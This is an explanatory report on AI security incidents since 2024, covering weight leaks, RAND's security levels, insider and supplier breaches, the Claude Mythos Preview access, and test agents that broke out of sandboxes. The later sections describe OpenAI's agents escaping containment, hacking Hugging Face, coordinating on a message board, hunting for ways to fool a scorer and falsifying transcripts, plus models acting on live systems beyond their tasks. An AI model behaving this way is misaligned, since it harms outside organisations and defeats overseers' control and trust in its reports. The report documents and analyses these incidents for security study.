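# How AI developers and governments have responded to AI security incidents since 2024

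## What is being protected, and from whom

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models that are at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2024 they have tightened their control over who can use their models, how the model files are protected, and how security problems are reported. Governments have added reporting duties, security standards and restrictions. Some of these measures respond to past incidents, while others are meant to stop a capable state from secretly copying a leading model, which may or may not have already happened.

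### Weights, know-how and live access

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them until the model responds usefully, and the resulting file is terabytes in size for leading models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gave the subject much of its vocabulary, and its case for guarding the weights first is largely about cost. A rival who wants to build an equivalent model needs the data, the methods, the staff and the computing power. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra; ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites billions in investment for the most powerful models now. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand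 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, from the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Customers normally send requests to the developer's own servers, often through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can refuse a request, log it or close the account. A thief runs the model on other servers, without these controls. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove that training by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning.

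No one can recall a stolen model file, because a copy works as well as the original and the thief can make more. The US telecommunications agency NTIA made a similar point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It observed that use and misuse become harder to monitor once people run a model locally. It also noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal tools such as takedown requests could help. Those tools would not help much against a government with its own data centres. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

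The know-how behind a model is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better or cheaper, whether developers apply them before, during or after training. This know-how is valuable because, according to the report, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

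A thief who steals weights gets one finished model that is ready to run, whereas stolen know-how, such as a training method, improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Someone who had stolen that idea before it was published would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new model. But a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though a thief who lacks them can still sell it. Some methods also stop giving an advantage within weeks because others discover them independently.

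Know-how is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it can leak from any of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal it. In October 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the company's internal chat service, through flaws in third-party products. An idea would be easier to move through a chat service than a terabyte-sized file.

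Live access to a model is the one asset that developers sell. An attacker who gets it without permission, say with a stolen key, can use the model at somebody else's expense or for purposes the developer forbids. A competitor may want outputs in bulk for distillation, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation copies abilities without copying weights. It works better with richer outputs, so developers care about reasoning traces, the intermediate working a model produces before its answer. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, described a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers at the firm Xint move these traces between models, which might make distillation cheaper. A developer can cut off live access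 by cancelling a key or closing an account, but it can't take back outputs that have already been collected.

### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

Amateurs try known tricks on whatever they can reach. Criminal groups want something to sell or hold to ransom. Insiders are employees, contractors or partners who misuse their legitimate access. Competitors want to skip the cost of research, and states want the capability itself or to deny a rival its lead.

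RAND graded attackers by the resources they could put into a single operation, then drew on interviews with about thirty experts to describe the protection needed against each grade. Developers, officials and journalists now use the resulting scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, as shorthand.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
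| SL2 | Professional opportunists: individual hackers, or capable groups making a low-priority attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
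| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access and infrastructure that took decades to build |

RAND hedged these definitions. A system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most such attempts, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and the requirements rise steeply. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. SL5 also requires the weights to sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is a judgement rather than a certification.

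The gap between SL3 and SL4 is more important than the even numbering makes it look. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 SL4-grade operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-grade ones. A developer that stops at SL3 is therefore exposed to attacks that are routine for those states.

SL3 also groups two unlike threats, a disgruntled senior researcher and a foreign criminal gang, because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND named them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Competitors have no row of their own. Industrial espionage falls under SL3, but a company whose government is willing to help it would belong further down the table. RAND's analysis of states also assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a much harder problem if its own government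 is prepared to use its powers at home.

The grades describe teams of people and their budgets, and AI has begun to blur the differences between them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, citing AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If that is right, an attack that RAND priced at $1 million in 2024 will become possible on a smaller budget, and a defence could drop to a lower grade even if nobody weakens it.

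Since 2026, the models themselves also belong on the list of threats. When OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The closest category on RAND's scale is the insider, since an agent working inside a developer starts with some legitimate access. But the fit is poor, because RAND's insider is a person with few resources, while a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted know-how to an employee who has no clearance for it, even if nobody intends it.

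### Three different events under one name

"AI security incident" can mean that someone broke into a developer's systems or that the developer itself leaked information. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company that serves other companies and is not itself a frontier developer, is an example of a break-in. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group took billing information and digital credentials that give people and programs access to other systems. Later that month, attackers came back through an outside cloud provider and also took datasets. This was ordinary cybercrime, and most of the remedy is standard cybersecurity.

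The term can also cover unauthorised use of a model without a break-in at its developer. In October 2026 the coding service OpenCode told some users that their keys to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had leaked, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night. This report comes from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic retelling of an article that a security vendor sponsored, so the sums may be unreliable. Anyone who holds a key can use it until its issuer cancels it, and the account's owner may not know that it has leaked. Checks on accounts and keys help against this kind of misuse, which guarding the weights does not prevent.

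In the remaining case, the AI is the intruder. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its systems had left a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In October 2026, three US agencies named such events "SI control incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of overseeing the agent. The agencies distinguish these incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from conventional cyber incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, according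 to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They want developers to stop agents from copying model weights, among other actions.

These categories can overlap. The same event was a break-in for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. The agencies' definition also covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat what it then does as instructed and exclude the event, even though the damage may be identical. Anyone counting incidents must first decide how to classify such cases, so two honest counts can differ widely.

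### What the public record can show

Secret thefts are hard to notice because the victim's files stay in place and careful thieves don't announce what they took. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record of known incidents therefore over-represents attackers who demand ransoms, run up bills or make mistakes. If there are no reports of states stealing weights, that could mean that states have not tried, have failed, or have succeeded in secret. Even control incidents, where the developer should hold the logs, can surface late. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, cites a false tip from an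 Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police that went unnoticed for 72 days.

Evidence about defences has a different weakness, because most of it comes from the defender. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, said that the labs' security levels were not publicly stated anywhere and offered a personal estimate instead. Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026), which reported in December on assessments of two developers, relied on unnamed people for the ratings. Companies have a fair reason for some of this silence, since a detailed description of a defence also helps attackers, but it makes a developer's claim to be secure weak evidence unless an outsider has checked it. An admission of weakness deserves more trust, because the company gains little by inventing one. In August 2026, according to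 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

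## Case reports of break-ins, leaks and stolen access at AI developers

The known cases since 2023 range from a model file shared on a message board to a Russian intelligence operation against Microsoft. Weights have leaked at least twice, both times after the developer had shared copies with others. In the other cases, intruders and insiders took documents, emails or keys, or used a model without authorisation.

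### Weights that recipients passed on

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA language models in early 2023 without a break-in. It announced the models in February and offered the weights to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, presumably after getting the files from an approved user. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it defended the way it had released the models. In July 2023 it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Open release made leaks of the weights irrelevant for Meta, but it doesn't help developers that want to keep their weights private.

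Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model and perhaps identify who leaked it.

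RAND's count of irreversible losses is based on these two leaks. Both show the risk of sharing weights with a limited group, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it would be to take weights from a developer that keeps them on its own servers.

### Stolen know-how, emails and keys

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. According to the newspaper, they told neither the public nor the FBI because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

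Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He linked the dismissal to his security warnings, but the company denied any connection. In its reply, OpenAI also said it had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined, but did not say what it had changed.

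The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips, systems and software that Google uses to run its AI supercomputers. While he still worked at Google, he was involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google confronted him in December 2023 after noticing a further upload, and prosecutors announced the charges in March 2024.

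In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or bodies it controlled, or knew that he would, but not that Beijing had sent him. His lawyers argued that the documents could hardly be secrets when thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected that defence, but it fairly describes the security problem, since Ding did not have to break into anything to read the files. Google said publicly that it already had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

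In January 2024, Microsoft, which develops its own AI models and is a major partner of OpenAI, disclosed that hackers had been reading some of its corporate email since late November. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government links it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had guessed the password of an old test account and used that account's permissions to reach the mailboxes of senior executives, members of the security and legal teams, and others. Microsoft noticed on 12 January and told the public a week later.

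Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the attackers had accessed source code or AI systems. In March 2024, it reported that they had used information from stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The first statement was premature, though it may have been honest. Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to older systems even where that disrupted its business, and in May 2024 it tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals.

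In the same month, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had reached some of the "secrets" stored there, which are the keys and passwords that applications use to connect to other services. A break-in at one host can therefore expose accounts at many other companies. Hugging Face disclosed the incident within days. It cancelled some keys, told users to replace theirs, and moved the secrets into a dedicated key management system. It did not say how many users the break-in affected.

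OpenAI's next publicly known data loss came through Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. In November 2025, an attacker copied Mixpanel data that included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, but no passwords, API keys or conversations with models. OpenAI told the public the day after Mixpanel handed over the affected data. It stopped using Mixpanel and said it would set stricter security requirements for its other suppliers. Contact details are worth much less than a model, but they can help an attacker write a convincing fake message to someone who holds an API key.

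### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had not been generally released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, described it as the company's most capable to date. Anthropic considered it good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to enable dangerous cyberattacks, so it limited access to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number of companies at about 40, including Microsoft, Apple and Google.

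Anthropic had already exposed information about Mythos before the April incident, which let people use the model itself. The company had left details in a publicly accessible database, and Fortune then revealed that the model existed.

Bloomberg first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised Bloomberg's evidence as a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of how it got in, what else it could reach and what it had done over the previous two weeks. Those details depend largely on the source's word.

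One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and so had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group used details of Anthropic's past practices to guess where the company had put the model. Those details had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also reported that the group combined the contractor's credentials with information from the Mercor leak.

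According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, another company's open-source tool, and a different group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about the people Mercor recruits. Mercor also handled data for several AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company after the breach.

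Tom's Hardware traced the chain back one step further, to allegedly fake security credentials that LiteLLM had obtained from a supplier called Delve. This link is the weakest, because false credentials can hide poor security from customers, but someone still has to find and exploit the weakness. There is better support for the rest of the chain, in which a flaw in a tool used by a supplier to the AI industry helped outsiders find an unreleased model at Anthropic.

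The group seems to have done little with its access. Bloomberg's source said that the group had built simple websites and run no cyberattacks. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a page on a security vendor's site, quoted the source as saying that the members wanted to "play around with new models, not wreak havoc". Tom's Hardware said that the group kept its requests mundane to avoid Anthropic's notice, and both explanations could be true. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

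In Anthropic's first response, a spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

### Whether the Risk Report describes the same event

On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report assessing the dangers its models posed up to mid-July. It includes an incident that sounds much like Bloomberg's story. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and annotate material for training models, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used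 it to run models outside their assigned work.

The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and the access ran through the vendor environment rather than the ordinary customer API. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

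Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects these contractors with the Discord group, but the dates fit closely. Anthropic says the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for two weeks, and exactly two weeks passed between the announcement on 7 April and Bloomberg's story on 21 April. If the tip was Bloomberg's request for comment, or came from someone who knew of the story, Anthropic would have shut off the access at about the time the article appeared. In both accounts, the access was also in a vendor's environment and extended to several models.

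The Risk Report describes several contractors and a technical flaw, while the press described one contractor, his online acquaintances and a lucky guess. The two versions may be compatible, since someone with a key may still need to know a hidden model's name to use it. The page on Secure.com's site says that the group used shared accounts and API keys belonging to contractors, which would reconcile the two versions. But the page is a vendor's promotional interview that retells other people's reporting, so it is weak evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. This doesn't contradict a shutdown two days earlier, because the article was relaying what Bloomberg had already reported.

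The Risk Report's omission of Discord is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the passage is in the part about biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic was assessing whether anyone could have used the access to get help with a weapon. The contractors' friends and hobbies hardly mattered to that question.

The two accounts most likely describe one event, and a count of incidents should include it once. If they were separate events, two groups would have reached the same restricted model through Anthropic's vendors in the same month, and the Risk Report would have discussed the obscure case at length while leaving out the famous one. That is possible, but less likely than two accounts of the same event differing in some details.

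### What the vendors' workers could already do

The contractors accessed Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers that are supposed to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. These separate programs screen conversations and cut off dangerous ones. The Next Web reports that they did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. Vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly basic threat actor.

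The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody saw a warning. Anthropic later had one of its models search the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

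That is reassuring about the past, though a model might miss a careful user. It is less reassuring about vendors, since Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one, and that a red-teaming role would have given them a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions. They would not have needed to steal a key. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that other gaps of this kind remain undiscovered.

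### How much harm the Mythos access did

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez after the April incident that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He also thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so partner companies probably had access.

The second argument is sound in general but doesn't apply here, because the group got in through a contractor to Anthropic rather than a partner company. The first is a guess. The group's success shows that a state could have used the same route, since a state could bribe or place a contractor more easily than hobbyists could find one, but it doesn't show that any state did.

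According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' conversations and judged the risk low. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) attributes the hostile cyber operations it describes between December 2025 and August 2026 to users of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and records no malicious activity on Mythos. The log review is better evidence about misuse than the April statement, which Anthropic made while it was still investigating. But the company missed the access for weeks until an outsider told it, so its monitoring of the vendor platforms was poor.

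thezvi agreed that a biological weapon was unlikely and worried most about distillation. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as the volume at which a distillation attack becomes successful, provided they also make the copying model better at dangerous tasks, as ai.rud.is explains. A few people building websites by hand would be slow to collect that many. An automated script with the same key would not be, and the group's own account of its activities can't settle which models it used or how heavily.

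Anthropic was able to close the route the same day it was told. Meta had no comparable way to contain the LLaMA leak, and if the contractors had found the weights of Mythos Preview instead of a key, the 90-minute response would have been too late.

### What has not come to light, and why

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This doesn't contradict RAND's count, because LLaMA and Miqu leaked from people who had received them, not through a break-in at the developer. The Mythos case and the October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks don't change the finding either. Anthropic said nobody took weights in the Mythos case, and the reported losses at Fireworks did not include weights.

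How each case became public helps to show how much that finding is worth.

| Case | Access or copying began | Public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google documents (Ding) | May 2022 | March 2024 | US prosecutors |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times |
| LLaMA weights | February or March 2023 | March 2023 | The leaker |
| Microsoft's email | November 2023 | January 2024 | Microsoft |
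| Mistral's Miqu weights | Not public | January 2024 | The leaker |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Not public | May 2024 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI customer data at Mixpanel | November 2025 | November 2025 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | Bloomberg |

The affected company was the first to disclose the incident in only three of these eight cases. Those three were Microsoft, a listed company with duties to its investors, and Hugging Face and OpenAI, which had users to warn. When a hacker in OpenAI's forum took only the company's own secrets in another case, OpenAI had no customers to warn and did not disclose the theft publicly. The same could happen with stolen model weights, since a developer could lose them without losing any customer records. New reporting laws have begun to change the incentive to stay silent, but they did not apply to most of these cases.

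Three other cases became public because someone involved wanted others to know. Two leakers posted their files online, and Bloomberg's source arranged a demonstration. Ding, whose case most resembles spying of those in the table, did not want others to know, and he went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's most technically capable companies.

The record also makes developers that say little look more secure, because the number of known incidents depends on candour as much as on security. Anthropic features heavily in the events of 2026 partly because it publishes its failures, in the stated hope that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Even the Risk Report is incomplete, because Anthropic redacted one incident in full.

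Within these limits, the cases show that the people who got in were employees or contractors, came through a supplier, or held a working password or key. Even Russian intelligence got into Microsoft by guessing a password. Anthropic has also caught intruders using stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, according to ai.rud.is, and it detected several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

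Such methods may be the most common because they are the easiest, or because they are the ones that leave traces a company can find. The cases don't show which explanation is right. Most of the losses happened in systems other than those holding the model weights. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model would not have protected OpenAI's forum, Google's documents or the key on Anthropic's vendor platform. For the same reason, none of these cases shows whether such a rule would stop someone trying to steal the weights.

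## Case reports of models breaking into outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The testers had asked the models to show how well they could attack software, but the models also attacked systems outside the test. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is the largest of these control incidents and has the fullest public record.

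### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To find out the most the models could do, it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access.

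Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but with more safeguards in place. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype of about the same size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandboxes could reach. They got into Hugging Face by using credentials that its users had left exposed online and by exploiting further flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached the company's internal messaging platform.

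Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The loss was small given how deep the access was, and an attacker with wider aims might have done much more. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used two of these accounts to relay traffic and store data, and had only read from the other two.

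Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring system alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a computing cluster. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

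That first statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did raise an internal alert on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaw they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

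OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alert did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. So the alerts worked, at least in part, but the people who received them did not respond firmly enough.

### What the agents were after

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff members wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described thousands of agents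 collaborating, which is more than METR counted.

The agents were copies of a few models reading one another's notes, so the participation of 700 agents is closer to one event that spread than to 700 independent events. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for calculating a rate of misbehaviour.

OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, so they could already produce the flags. But some had read the published description of the test and wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),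 the company's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

Hugging Face's investigators could see which files the agents opened, and thought the intruder was looking for models, datasets and reference solutions. METR may have reached a different conclusion because it could also read the reasoning the agents had written down beforehand.

Broken tasks also contributed to the attack. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR says that some tasks were impossible because the weakness in question could not be exploited, which the test's builders had not realised. Agents trained to keep trying had no honest way to finish these tasks. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training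 run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had rewarded them for it. Some agents refused to join the attack, while others wrote that it was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

The outside investigation was unusually thorough. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

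METR's investigation also had limits, most of which METR spelled out. OpenAI chose the period to examine. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network or the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says the report points out every removal that was important to its conclusions. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting choices.

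METR's work therefore supports the account of scale and motive during about one week in July. Readers still depend on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings and the repairs. The two reports agree on the main facts, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

### Tests left open by mistake and tests meant to be online

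OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced them to a mistake in a test environment run by another organisation. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

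Anthropic concluded that its internal security had played no part in these incidents. This is a fair account of how the models reached outside systems, since the test environment belonged to someone else. But Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on that environment's settings as the only layer of defence, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations by third parties.

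The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In its summary, Anthropic describes this as one incident and does not say how many runs or organisations it affected.

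Checking the settings before each run would probably have prevented the three cases of 30 July, but not the institute's case, because its settings were as intended. When a test needs the internet, only the instructions, the model's training and live monitoring can keep the model within its task. Confusion about whether the systems are real is also a weaker explanation when the tester has opened the connection deliberately. In the misconfigured tests, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have interpreted signs of the real internet as part of the simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic had not determined how far they had recognised that the systems were real, but it still counted their willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task as a failure in itself.

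Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The case adds to the evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. NPR doesn't say how many organisations or runs were involved, so the case can't be compared with the others in size.

### Whether ordinary products would do the same

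OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had all reduced the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. This was reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model can attack systems if it refuses to try. The tests also gave models difficult tasks many times and rewarded persistence. These conditions are very different from ordinary use, such as a customer asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, so the breaches are poor evidence of how often deployed products attack outside systems.

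After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their ExploitGym task. The behaviour was more than 100 times rarer when models ran with the software and standing instructions that surround OpenAI's products. OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary and says that they used the set-up of Codex, its coding product, while the accompanying post names ChatGPT. Because the result is a ratio, it can't show how often a deployed product would compromise outside systems, and even a rare behaviour may turn up when millions of people use a model.

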